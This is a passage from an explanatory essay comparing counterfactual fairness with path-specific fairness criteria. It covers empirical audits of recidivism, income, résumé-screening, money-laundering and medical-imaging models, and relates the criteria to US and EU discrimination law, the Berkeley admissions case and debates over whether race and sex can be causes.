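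Nabi and Shpitser tried their constrained fitting on two datasets. The first was COMPAS, a set of court records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict who will reoffend within two years. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Without a constraint, the direct effect was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding the ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model lowered it further, to 64.0%. The constrained model may have lost less accuracy because it can still let race raise some predictions and lower others, as long as the average effect stays within the bounds.

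The second dataset was the Adult census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Nabi and Shpitser disallowed the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Together these came to an odds ratio of 3.16 in favor of men, and removing them cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. About three quarters of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the fair model. But Chiappa traced most of this loss to the way the method averages over a person's record, so the ten-point drop reflects that method more than path-specific fairness.

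These studies all measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which Kusner and colleagues warn may themselves reflect historical bias. If police make more arrests in some neighborhoods because they patrol them more, a predictor that leaves out the effect of patrols will match the arrest records less well and so get a lower accuracy score.

### Programs that screen résumés

Current audits apply the path-specific approach to language models. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tested four language models and four models that read images, all older than the best systems of late 2026. They drew 60,884 profiles from US population surveys, covering five occupations, and turned them into résumés by fixed rules. This keeps the normal links between a person's sex, education and work history, which earlier audits usually broke by inserting a name or a gender into a résumé. Each model then scored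 every applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

Yu and colleagues counted education and years of experience as allowed mediators, and name and home state as disallowed ones. The two sets of mediators may influence each other, so the effect of changing one depends on whether the other has already changed. The researchers therefore computed each effect in both orders and averaged the results.

They tested 120 cases, one for each combination of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (sex or race). In 53 cases, the attribute affected scores through both groups of mediators (qualifications, and name and state). In six it affected them only through qualifications, and in another six only through name and state. In six more, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving a total effect indistinguishable from zero, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have missed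 them.

In their most striking but also most doubtful result, Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's sex or race and carried no photograph. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from items such as names or education and then used it. But by their own definition, an effect that runs through a name is indirect. A program that receives only the résumé can respond to sex or race only through something written there. The 49 "direct" effects must therefore come from details that the coded mediators miss, or from estimation error. The coding of names could be one source, because the method merges categories that have too many values, and a program can still distinguish two names that the auditor has put in the same group. The models may well have responded to sex or race in these cases, but the split between direct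 and indirect effects is unreliable.

A second problem is that the profiles describe people who already work in the occupation. Sex affects who enters an occupation, so the women in the sample may differ from the men in ways unrelated to how sex shapes qualifications. This selection problem, which Fawkes and colleagues also found in the law school data, weakens the estimates for education and experience in particular.

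Yu and colleagues also count an effect whenever its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so the counts do not measure how large the effects were. They acknowledge that the models' true bias is unknown, and suggest testing the method on models with a known bias planted along one path.

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by changing the input directly. Adding a photograph to the same résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. Swapping the name on a résumé and scoring it again shows how the program responds to names, regardless of the causal graph. The auditor needs a graph only to say how much of a difference in qualifications is due to sex.

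### Money-laundering alerts

Banks have to flag suspicious transfers, and regulators expect them to treat a customer's country as a sign of risk. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues measured both kinds of fairness for three programs that flag such transfers (*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, 2026). They used about five million synthetic transactions, assigned each account a country based on its bank's name or its currency, and combined how often and how much the account transferred into one mediator. They treated the path from country through this mediator as legitimate and the direct path from country as unfair.

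For the flip rate, an individual-level measure, they changed every sender's country to the United States and counted how many flags changed. For the path-specific measure, they compared each of 21 countries with the United States and divided the direct and indirect effects by the share of transactions flagged when every sender is American. F1 in the table combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of laundering caught.

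| Program | F1 without and with country and behavior | Share flagged, all senders American | Flip rate | Median direct effect | Median indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.248% | 0.15% | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| GIN (graph neural network) | 0.20, 0.42 | 0.093% | 0.21% | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| PNA (graph neural network) | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.035% | 0.14% | 0.09 | −0.15 |

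Multerer and colleagues call GIN the least fair of the three. Its medians don't show how widely the effects varied by country. The direct effect was −0.79 for Canada and +5.90 for Saudi Arabia, so changing the country label from the United States to Saudi Arabia raised the flagging rate by almost six times the baseline. GIN also gained the most from the added data, which they take as an example of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but a comparison of only three programs can at most suggest one. In the synthetic data, 0.45% of transactions from Saudi Arabia were laundering, against about 0.1% for most countries, so GIN may simply have learned a difference that was in the data.

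PNA's average path-specific effects are close to zero, but its individual decisions are the most sensitive of the three programs when the flip rate is compared with the share of transactions flagged. Multerer and colleagues describe PNA as the program least affected by country because its path-specific effects are small and its flip rate, 0.14%, is the lowest. But flags are rare, and that flip rate is four times the share of transactions PNA flags when all senders are American. For XGBoost, the flip rate is about 60% of the flagged share. (The paper prints the flagged shares without a percent sign, but they fit its precision and recall figures only as percentages.)

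Some of those flips are artifacts. Changing the country of many accounts at once changes how the networks' inputs are scaled, which flipped a few transactions that were already American. More seriously, the audit skips abduction, the step that carries a person's own background into the counterfactual world. It replaces an account's actual behavior with the behavior a regression predicts for an American account with the same other features. For Maria, this would mean giving her an average man's work history instead of the one she would have had as a man. Some flags would therefore change even if country had no effect on behavior. The flip rate thus overstates violations of counterfactual fairness by an unknown amount.

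### Medical scans

Path-specific effects are even harder to measure with images. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) consider programs that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. They reject counterfactual fairness as too strict for this purpose because some diseases are more common in one sex. They let sex affect the prediction through the disease itself, but not through any other effect on the scan's appearance.

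Their method trains one network to alter the scans slightly and a second to predict the patient's sex from the altered scan and the true diagnosis. Training continues until the second network predicts poorly. If the altered scan carried no information about sex beyond what the diagnosis provides, the disallowed effect would be zero and the program would satisfy equalized odds. On one set of X-rays, the method cut a measure of unequal errors from 0.0112 to 0.0012, while accuracy fell from 85.87% to 85.80%.

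For real scans, however, Tian and colleagues report only such group measures. Their proof shows that removing the information about sex guarantees equal error rates, but error rates can be equal even when the information remains. They computed the disallowed effect itself only in a small synthetic model with known equations. The method reduced that effect from 0.284 to 0.027 and kept nearly all of the allowed effect (0.171 of 0.182). A rival method reduced the disallowed effect almost as much, to 0.038, but kept only 0.061 of the allowed one. The synthetic test shows that the method can separate the two paths when the graph is right, but the hospital results show only that the gaps between groups shrank.

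### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues judge fairness constraints by their consequences rather than by lost accuracy. They prove that when a policy is constrained by either criterion, there is almost always an available alternative that every stakeholder would prefer.

Their example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. A stakeholder values admitting an applicant with record x at

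u(x) = P(the applicant graduates if admitted | x) + λ · 1[the applicant belongs to the target group].

The second term adds λ for members of a group that the college wants to enroll more of. Stakeholders may disagree about λ, as long as it isn't negative, but they must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the same budget is better for every stakeholder.

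The proof starts from the fact that, given these preferences, any policy that is not dominated must admit everyone above a cutoff in each group and nobody below it. With two groups there are two cutoffs, and the budget determines one once the other is chosen. A causal criterion then imposes a separate condition for each kind of record it distinguishes. There are more conditions than cutoffs, so a pair of cutoffs can meet them all only by coincidence, and a small change in the applicant pool would make it fail. The result therefore holds "almost always", meaning that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible distributions.

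Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated an admissions committee that could admit half of 100,000 applicants, a third of whom were in the target group. The committee saw only each applicant's race and test score. For each criterion, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfied it, then found another policy that produced more graduates and admitted more students from the target group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission.

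The lottery follows from applying the fairness requirement to the record with the highest chance of admission, p. Applicants with that record must have the same chance, on average, across the records they might have had as members of the other group. No record has a chance above p, so the average can equal p only if all of those records have chance p. If the applicants could have had any test score as members of the other group, every record in that group must have chance p. Applying the requirement again from those records gives everyone in the first group chance p too. Adding a variable that race does not affect, such as age, would not help much, because the college could then admit by age but still not by test score.

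In the simulation, moving an applicant into the target group lowers their educational opportunities, e, and their academic preparation, m, by one unit each. The formula for the test score includes the product of e and m, so the score falls by 7 + e + m points, or nine points on average. But e and m are unrecorded and normally distributed, so every counterfactual score is possible, however unlikely. Exact fairness therefore requires a lottery, even though most scores would move by a similar amount. A cutoff about nine points lower for the target group would be nearly fair, since a change of race would alter the decision for only a few applicants in a hundred, all of them near the cutoff.

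Without the product term, every score would fall by eight points. A cutoff eight points lower for the target group would then be counterfactually fair. It would also be the best policy for a stakeholder with a particular positive λ, so no other policy would dominate it. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery result doesn't apply when effects are constant, but they expect such cases to be rare because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways.

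The Level 3 law school predictor did not become a lottery because it relies on the assumption that errors are additive, which makes each student's counterfactual record a fixed function of the real one. A designer who wants an exactly fair rule that still uses test scores needs some assumption of this kind, and no experiment can confirm it.

The theorem is also weaker against Nabi and Shpitser's criterion than against counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that path-specific policies conditioning on only part of the record are typically dominated too. But the theorem requires the criterion to distinguish at least two kinds of record, and Nabi and Shpitser constrain only a single average over the whole population. Two cutoffs can satisfy a budget and one further condition, so the counting argument doesn't rule out an efficient policy, though it doesn't guarantee one.

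A defender of the criteria can also object that the stakeholders all care only about graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to change a decision might prefer the fair policy despite its results. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather choose policies by their expected consequences and include any preference for diversity in the utility function. They admit that this has its own difficulties, since a college would have to estimate the effects of admission and find out what people want.

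### The price of each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that fairness and utility usually conflict, and calculate how much each causal path contributes to the lost utility. They define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in a predictor's error when the designer removes the effect along one more path. The remaining effects must stay the same size as in the true outcome. Without this requirement, the path-specific criterion would let the warehouse give the fitness test ten times its proper weight.

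Suppose recruiters' past scores (Y) depend only on work history (B), sex (A) and noise, with Y = B − 2A + noise. Half the applicants are women, and U_B, the part of work history not caused by sex, has variance 1. Sex has a direct effect of −2 on the score and an indirect effect of −2 through work history.

| Effects removed | Best linear prediction | Added squared error | Gap between men and women |
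|---|---|---|---|
| None | B − 2A | 0 | 4 |
| Direct | B − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Indirect | 2 − 2A | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 for everyone | 5 | 0 |

The cost of a path depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect adds 1 to the error if it goes first, but 3 if the indirect effect has already gone. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which gives 2 for the direct effect and 3 for the indirect one. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint cost among its contributors. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the cost. Here the direct path gives 1 point of reduction per unit of error and the indirect path gives about 0.67, so a firm that could afford to remove only one would start with the direct effect. (In the paper's own linear example, the formula for the total cost counts only half of the term that arises because the attribute and the mediator are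 correlated.)

The total of 5 is more than counterfactual fairness requires. The rule B + 2A − 2 is counterfactually fair and adds only 4, because it still rewards people whose careers were steadier than expected for their sex. Plečko and Bareinboim's fully fair predictor can't do this, because it must bring the direct and indirect effects to zero separately. A bonus along one path can't offset a loss along the other, so a linear rule has to ignore work history.

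They applied the method to 2018 US census data to predict government employees' salaries. Removing any of the effects of sex made the predictions worse. Removing the indirect effect, through family status, education and work, worsened them the most, while removing the direct effect reduced the gap the most relative to how much it worsened the predictions.

On COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim measured how well a score ranks people who reoffend above people who do not, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered this measure by about 12 points and narrowed the gap between groups by 5 percentage points. Removing the association due to age and sex lowered it by about 6 points and narrowed the gap by 3 percentage points. Removing the direct effect barely lowered it, and they infer that this effect plays no significant role in the prediction. Nabi and Shpitser had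 found a direct odds ratio of 1.3 in the same court records. The two analyses grouped race differently, and the later one counted juvenile offenses and the severity of the charge among the mediators, so it may have classified as indirect part of what the first called a direct effect. Neither analysis can show which list of mediators is right.

This accounting is laborious for protected attributes with many values, such as age, because an analyst would have to compare every pair of ages. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparisons with slopes. Along a disallowed path, the product of the slopes of successive arrows must be zero at every point. Along an allowed path, each slope must match the corresponding slope in the real process, so that a recidivism score reflects prior offenses exactly as much as the data warrant.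 When no predictor meets both requirements, the method lets the designer trade one off against the other.

### Fair scores and real risk

A more basic complaint than the one about accuracy is that a fair prediction can leave out a real risk. In the loan example of Kusner and colleagues, prejudiced employers turn away qualified job applicants, who then default more often. The cause is unjust, but the defaults still happen, so a lender who uses a counterfactually fair score will lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers will take on debts they cannot repay.

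Silva answers that the definition only limits the information a rule may use, so a lender can adopt a fair score without believing that the protected attribute has no effect on default. Kusner and colleagues likewise keep the prediction Ŷ separate from the outcome Y, and describe their procedure as finding the closest fair approximation to Y. The lender could use the fair score to decide who gets a loan and an ordinary forecast to decide how much money to keep in reserve for defaults.

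This answers the objection that fair predictions rest on a mistake about risk, but someone still has to bear the cost, whether the lender, other borrowers through higher interest rates, or the public through a guarantee. It also works better for some decisions than others. A bank can set money aside for bad loans, but a doctor who leaves a patient's sex out of a diagnosis may miss the disease.

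## Which criterion fits what law and ethics call discrimination?

Whether a fair rule is worth its drawbacks depends partly on whether the effect it removes was discrimination. American courts have a test for discrimination, which advocates of the path-specific approach cite as support.

### The Carson test

Bethlehem Steel dismissed Cathy Carson before her probationary period ended. Carson, the supervisor who dismissed her, and the employee who replaced her were all white. She sued for race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The trial judge thought that a replacement of the same race defeated her claim. The Seventh Circuit called that a mistake in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), but Carson still lost her appeal because she had too little evidence against the company's explanation that she did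 mediocre work and quarreled with colleagues.

The Seventh Circuit wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had remained the same". (Nabi and Shpitser quote the last words as "had been the same".) The court has kept this test in later cases.

Nabi and Shpitser, like Pearl, take "everything else" to mean the job characteristics that the applicant has under her actual sex. The test changes only the sex that the employer sees, so it measures a natural direct effect. The rule F + B − 2A fails this test for Maria because it gives her 6 points but would give 8 to a man with her record.

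A natural direct effect is an average, however, and the judges were asking about one employee. They noted that discrimination laws "protect persons, not classes". They imagined an employer who keeps white workers ranked in the top half of the staff but Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. A Black employee at the 60th percentile loses her job, and the employer can't undo that by hiring another Black person later. In an average, though, opposite effects can cancel, as they did at the startup that favored men among the young and women among the old and so had a natural direct effect of zero. The Carson test therefore corresponds to a direct effect for one individual, measured on that person's actual record. An auditor can easily check this for a computer program by entering the same record with the other sex and comparing the scores, without structural equations or cross-world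 independence. Nobody can rerun a human employer's decision, so a court has to infer the answer from evidence.

The sentence can also be read as supporting counterfactual fairness. Had Carson been Black from birth, many other things about her life would have differed, so "everything else" could mean just the things that race does not affect, which are the background variables U. An analyst applying the test to Maria would keep her U_F and U_B, change her sex, and let her fitness and work history change with it, which is the three-step computation.

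The judges' illustration counts against this reading because they hold the employee's ranking fixed even though race could have influenced it. Suppose supervisors rank Black employees 20 percentile points too low, and the company dismisses everyone in the bottom half. An employee who deserves the 60th percentile gets the 40th and loses her job, but so does every white employee ranked at the 40th. With the ranking held fixed, race makes no difference, whereas counterfactual fairness detects the bias. A lawyer could also challenge the bias under the direct reading by arguing that the evaluation is part of the employer's decision rather than part of "everything else". The direct reading is better, but its result depends on where the employer's decision begins.

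The Carson test also protects men. F + B passes it because sex is not an input. F + B + 2A, which met the path-specific criterion, and F + B + 3A, which met counterfactual fairness, both fail it because a man with Maria's record would score two points lower under the first and three points lower under the second. The third point faces a further obstacle because it makes up for the fitness test, and Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex since 1991. The warehouse could satisfy the path-specific criterion without any bonus by dropping work history and scoring applicants on F alone. To satisfy counterfactual fairness without using sex, it would have to drop the fitness test as well, which would leave nothing to score.

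### Legal doctrines as sets of paths

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means a neutral practice harms one group more than others. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim translate these ideas into causal terms.

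| Legal idea | Causal translation | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | The direct path | Points added or subtracted for sex |
| Disparate impact | Paths through mediators, and links through common causes | The fitness test and the career gap |
| Business necessity | The paths or links that the employer may keep | The fitness test, if the job requires fitness |

Under this translation, the path-specific criterion is closer to the law than counterfactual fairness, which does not allow for a business necessity defense. Plečko and Bareinboim call that defense the essence of disparate impact. But the translation fails in several places.

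In a disparate-impact claim, "cause" refers to the effect of an employment practice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the three steps of a claim in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

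In the first step, the plaintiff has to show that the practice caused a gap between groups, but not that race caused anything. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, because neither had much to do with the job and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. It did not matter whether race had caused anyone to leave school early. Similarly, a believer rejected by Zhang and Bareinboim's company, which hired only on education, could get past the first step. Plečko and Bareinboim's translation covers this case because it includes common causes, which counterfactual fairness and Nabi and Shpitser's criterion leave out.

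A gap in the workforce alone is not enough, though. In *Wards Cove* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the better jobs outside the cannery lines went mostly to white people. The Supreme Court required them to identify the specific practice responsible. That requirement resembles an analyst's division of a gap into paths, but practices and paths don't correspond one to one, because a single interview can open several paths and a path can run through several practices.

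The path-specific criterion has no counterpart to the third step of Title VII's disparate-impact analysis. Suppose two fitness tests predict warehouse performance equally well, but women score on average one point lower than men on the first and half a point lower on the second. If the firm has labeled the path through fitness as allowed, the path-specific criterion permits either test. Under Title VII, a firm that insists on the first test could lose. Business necessity depends on the available alternatives, but a fixed path label doesn't change with them.

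The law also limits offsetting one disparity with another. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used an exam that Black candidates failed more often than white candidates, but it ultimately promoted a larger share of the Black candidates. The Supreme Court did not accept the final result as a defense of the exam. A path-specific constraint on the sum of several disallowed paths would allow this offsetting, so an analyst who wants to follow *Teal* has to test each path separately.

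Finally, disparate treatment includes choosing a neutral rule for a discriminatory reason, which creates no direct path. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear such a case, as Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say that officials designed a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective middle schools to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A court at first dismissed the case because Asian Americans' share of admitted students was not below their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that officials targeted it.

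Race is not an input to the decision in Montgomery County, so changing one child's race would not directly change the outcome. The alleged wrong is the officials' reason for choosing the rule. Both criteria take the rule as given, and an effect of race through, say, a child's neighborhood would be the same whatever the officials intended.

### How strong is disparate-impact law now?

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the provision is still in force, but federal agencies are retreating from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing every disparate-impact law, including Title VII (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). That December the Department of Justice (2025) deleted disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers race discrimination by recipients of federal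 money, and the Department of Transportation has issued a matching rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned disparate impact for lending in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). HUD, the federal housing department, proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts.

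The largest change for employment is a June 2026 opinion in which the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for effects regardless of intent. The Office says a disparate impact matters only as a sign of hidden intent. It also says that tests and background checks count as job-related unless they are irrational, and that an employer has to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. In October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

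None of this repeals the statute. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and so can people suing under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel would treat almost every path through a mediator as allowed. It would disallow little besides the direct path and paths through arbitrary requirements, so the path-specific criterion would become close to a test for direct effects. Counterfactual fairness fits this view even less well. It implies demographic parity when the protected attribute shares no causes with other variables, and the Office objects to the EEOC's approach because it works as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The Office also counts neutral changes as intentional discrimination if they are made to alter racial balance. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*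 (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. Under that view, even removing an input because of its effect on one race can be risky.

European Union law is stricter on employers. Under the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, a neutral criterion that would put one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". A fitness test that is merely convenient would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel but not the directive. The same scoring rule can therefore have different allowed paths in Ohio and in Spain. The path-specific criterion can easily express this difference, while counterfactual fairness gives the same answer in both places.

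### Was department choice an allowed path at Berkeley?

Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions are the standard test case for how much depends on these labels. Overall, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of men and 34.6% of women. The gap was wider in the six largest departments, at 44.5% against 30.4%, and this is the 14-point difference that Plečko and Bareinboim discuss.

In the published figures for those six departments, about 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants. A rough calculation with the mediation formula gives the admission rate men would have had if they had kept their choice of department but faced the women's admission rates, which is 51.6%. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore about +7 percentage points, and the effect through department choice is about −21. These estimates assume that no hidden cause affects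 both where people apply and whether they get in, and the +7 depends heavily on just 133 women. Still, an analyst would find discrimination against women only by disallowing the path through department choice, and would then find a great deal.

The argument for allowing sex to affect admission through department choice is that each department could choose only among its own applicants. A man who applied to a crowded department faced the same poor odds as the women there. Giving women a bonus to offset the department's popularity would put him behind them for a reason unrelated to his application. And if applicants chose their departments freely, the university was respecting their decisions.

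Peter Bickel and his colleagues, who published the Berkeley analysis in 1975, doubted that the choices were so free. They thought upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. The path also runs from sex to department to admission, and the university controls the second step by deciding how many places each department gets. It could have reduced the effect by moving places to the fields where women applied, even if no applicant had chosen differently.

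Both arguments are sound because they apply to different decisions. Department choice is an allowed path for a committee ranking applications. It is much harder to defend as one for the administrators who divided places among departments, because they created the second arrow.

### Should all paths count, or only some?

The moral case for counting every path starts from the idea that people should not lose out because of something they did not choose. Maria did not choose her sex, and under F + B being a woman lowers her score by three points. It makes no difference to her whether she loses them through prejudice, upbringing or physique. The economist John Roemer made this idea precise in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He sorts people into types by circumstances beyond their control, then compares their effort by their rank within their type. The additive warehouse model works in a similar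 way. Under F + B + 3A, Maria gets credit for being two points fitter than the average woman and for working a year longer without a break, exactly as a man would for being that far above the average man.

Allowing paths also lets disadvantages accumulate, because if every institution allows the paths it did not create, nobody corrects the disadvantages those paths carry. A school can say it didn't cause a pupil's poor start, a university that it didn't cause the school grades, and an employer that it didn't cause the degree.

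But the argument from choice also applies to a person's build, which is part of U_F and which counterfactual fairness does not correct for. A slightly built man who loses points on the fitness test has no more control over his build than Maria has over her sex. A defender has to explain why sex deserves correction when build does not. The usual answer is that societies have long used sex and race to oppress whole groups. That is a good reason to protect those attributes, but it relies on the history of groups, while the original argument was about what individuals choose.

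One argument for counting only some paths is that whoever is hired has to be able to lift the boxes. Under F + B + 3A, a woman with 4 on the test and one year of unbroken work gets 8 points, and a man with 5 and two years gets 7. If the work is unsafe for anyone who scores below 5, hiring her would put her co-workers at risk, even if she would have scored 5 as a man. Another argument is that an employer is responsible for what it does to applicants, and a small firm can fairly object to having to compensate for the way an entire society divides up childcare.

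Job relevance is a weaker defense than it looks, however, because employers design the jobs. With a hoist, workers who score 4 might be able to do the job safely. A safety requirement also justifies a minimum score on the test, but it does not obviously justify an extra point for every further unit of fitness, which is what F + B awards. At the alternative-practice step of Title VII, a court can ask whether the employer could redesign the job or use only a minimum score. A criterion that only marks the path as allowed does not address either question.

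### Paths that are partly fair

Some paths are neither wholly fair nor wholly unfair. Women in the warehouse model average two fewer years of unbroken work than men. Suppose one of those years goes to caring for children and the other to seasonal jobs they preferred, and the firm regards only the first as an unfair reason for a lower score. Under F + B, the disallowed effect is then −1 instead of −2, and a one-point bonus for women would remove it.

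A firm that records only the total years cannot know how many are due to each reason. It might use Nabi and Shpitser's bounds to allow an effect of up to one point through the career gap. But a bound limits only the size of an effect, so the remaining point might be due entirely to childcare.

It is better to measure the unfair part. Let C be the years an applicant has spent out of work caring for someone, averaging one for women and zero for men, and let

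B = 3 − A − C + U_B.

The firm can then score applicants by F + B + C. Each year of caring lowers B by one and raises C by one, so caring no longer affects the score, while the seasonal jobs still do. Sex is not an input, so the rule also passes the Carson test. A man who stayed home with his children gets the same credit. The method depends on honest records of why people stopped working, which applicants may reasonably not want to tell an employer. At Berkeley, the method would have required knowing how much of each applicant's choice came from interest and how much from discouragement, which the applicants themselves may not have known.

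### Who chooses the paths?

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue" and take human intuition as their gold standard for judging whether an approach is fair. Plečko and Bareinboim look to social scientists, policymakers and legal experts for the norms. But a firm that audits its own program will often draw the graph and label the paths itself. If the warehouse allows both the test and the career gap, F + B passes without any bonus. Critics can fairly object that such a criterion lets an institution excuse its own conduct by choosing which paths to allow.

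Much of the remedy depends on who bears the burden of proof. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court required the plaintiff to prove that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991, so the employer now has to prove that the practice is job-related. The causal equivalent is the skeptic viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues, under which every path is suspect until someone justifies it. The Office of Legal Counsel's presumption that requirements are job-related is close to their opposite, benevolent viewpoint. Under the skeptic viewpoint, the individual version of the path-specific criterion differs from counterfactual fairness only in allowing the paths that the employer has justified, so the two criteria coincide if the employer justifies none.

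Defenders of path-specific criteria reply that counterfactual fairness involves the same kind of judgment, because someone must decide which attributes to protect. They are partly right, since that decision is a value judgment, as Silva accepts. Changing the list of protected attributes can also have awkward consequences. If an analyst followed Kusner and colleagues' suggestion and left gender off the list at Berkeley, counterfactual fairness would no longer forbid a department from directly marking women down.

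Counterfactual fairness leaves an institution less room to excuse itself than path-specific effects do. It depends on which attributes are protected, and Title VII lists them: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. An employer can't remove one because its program fails the test. Path-specific effects also depend on which causal paths are labeled fair or unfair. Those labels vary from job to job, and the people who know most about a job usually work for the employer. Even under counterfactual fairness, though, an institution can choose a convenient causal graph, such as one in which race has no influence on where people live.

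An institution that uses path-specific criteria can reduce the problem by publishing the effect along each path before applying any labels. For F + B, the warehouse would report an effect of −1 through the test and −2 through the career gap. An applicant who thinks the test should not count can then add the two effects and find that the rule lowers women's scores by three points.

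## Does it make sense to ask what would have happened had a person been of another race or sex?

Reporting that sex has an effect of −1 through the test and −2 through the career gap assumes that sex can be a cause. Both criteria compare Maria, in whole or in part, with a version of herself who is a man. Some statisticians deny that this comparison is meaningful, while some philosophers and legal scholars object that it misrepresents what sex and race are.

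### Can an attribute be a cause?

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could be a treatment in an experiment, a position he and Donald Rubin summarized as "no causation without manipulation". A patient is the same patient whether a researcher gives or withholds a drug, but in Holland's view a person whose race changed would no longer be the same unit. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, notes that most statisticians in this tradition agree with him. If they are right, F(0), Maria's test result as a man, is undefined, rather than just unknown.

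If the question makes no sense, counterfactual fairness has no content, because it depends on the whole record Maria would have had as a man. A path-specific criterion would keep the direct effect on Maria's actual record, which an auditor finds by changing one entry in the program's input. That manipulates the program, not Maria. The effect through the career gap would be undefined, because it depends on B(0), the career she would have had as a man.

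The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused defining an effect with estimating it. The moon causes tides, although nobody can move it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour's 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*, defends the causal view and discusses when race and sex can count as causes even for someone who applies the word only to interventions and events. Kusner and colleagues cite the commentary for the claim that unfairness is real if a plausible causal chain leads from the attribute to the decision, whether or not anyone could start that chain. They treat an intervention on race as a "notational shortcut" for a set of more specific interventions that may each be possible but cannot all be carried out together.

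For Maria, the shortcut might stand for a man's name on her application and a spouse who stayed home with the children. Both could have happened. But the shortcut has no definite meaning until someone lists the events it stands for, and different lists give different values of B(0). A path-specific criterion requires the analyst to write out part of the list, whereas counterfactual fairness allows all of it to remain implicit in the symbol A.

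Silva dismisses the objection as an "old favorite zombie". He reconstructs it as the argument that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and no obvious intervention controls all of them. The conclusion doesn't follow, since one aspect can have effects even if nobody can change the whole. But this defends only the effects of individual aspects, and counterfactual fairness needs an effect of race as a whole. Silva also quotes a textbook's jibe that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in race and sex not affecting SAT scores. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Holland's argument.

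The objection is weaker for sex than for race, because sex is almost random at conception, while race depends on the family a person is born into. Even for sex, this randomness identifies only an average total effect. It doesn't establish whether a boy conceived in Maria's place would have been *Maria*. The structural model stipulates that anyone with her U_F and U_B counts as her. Counterfactual fairness relies on that stipulation, as do nested counterfactuals that combine a career lived as a man with treatment received as a woman.

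### Is race made of what the graph calls its effects?

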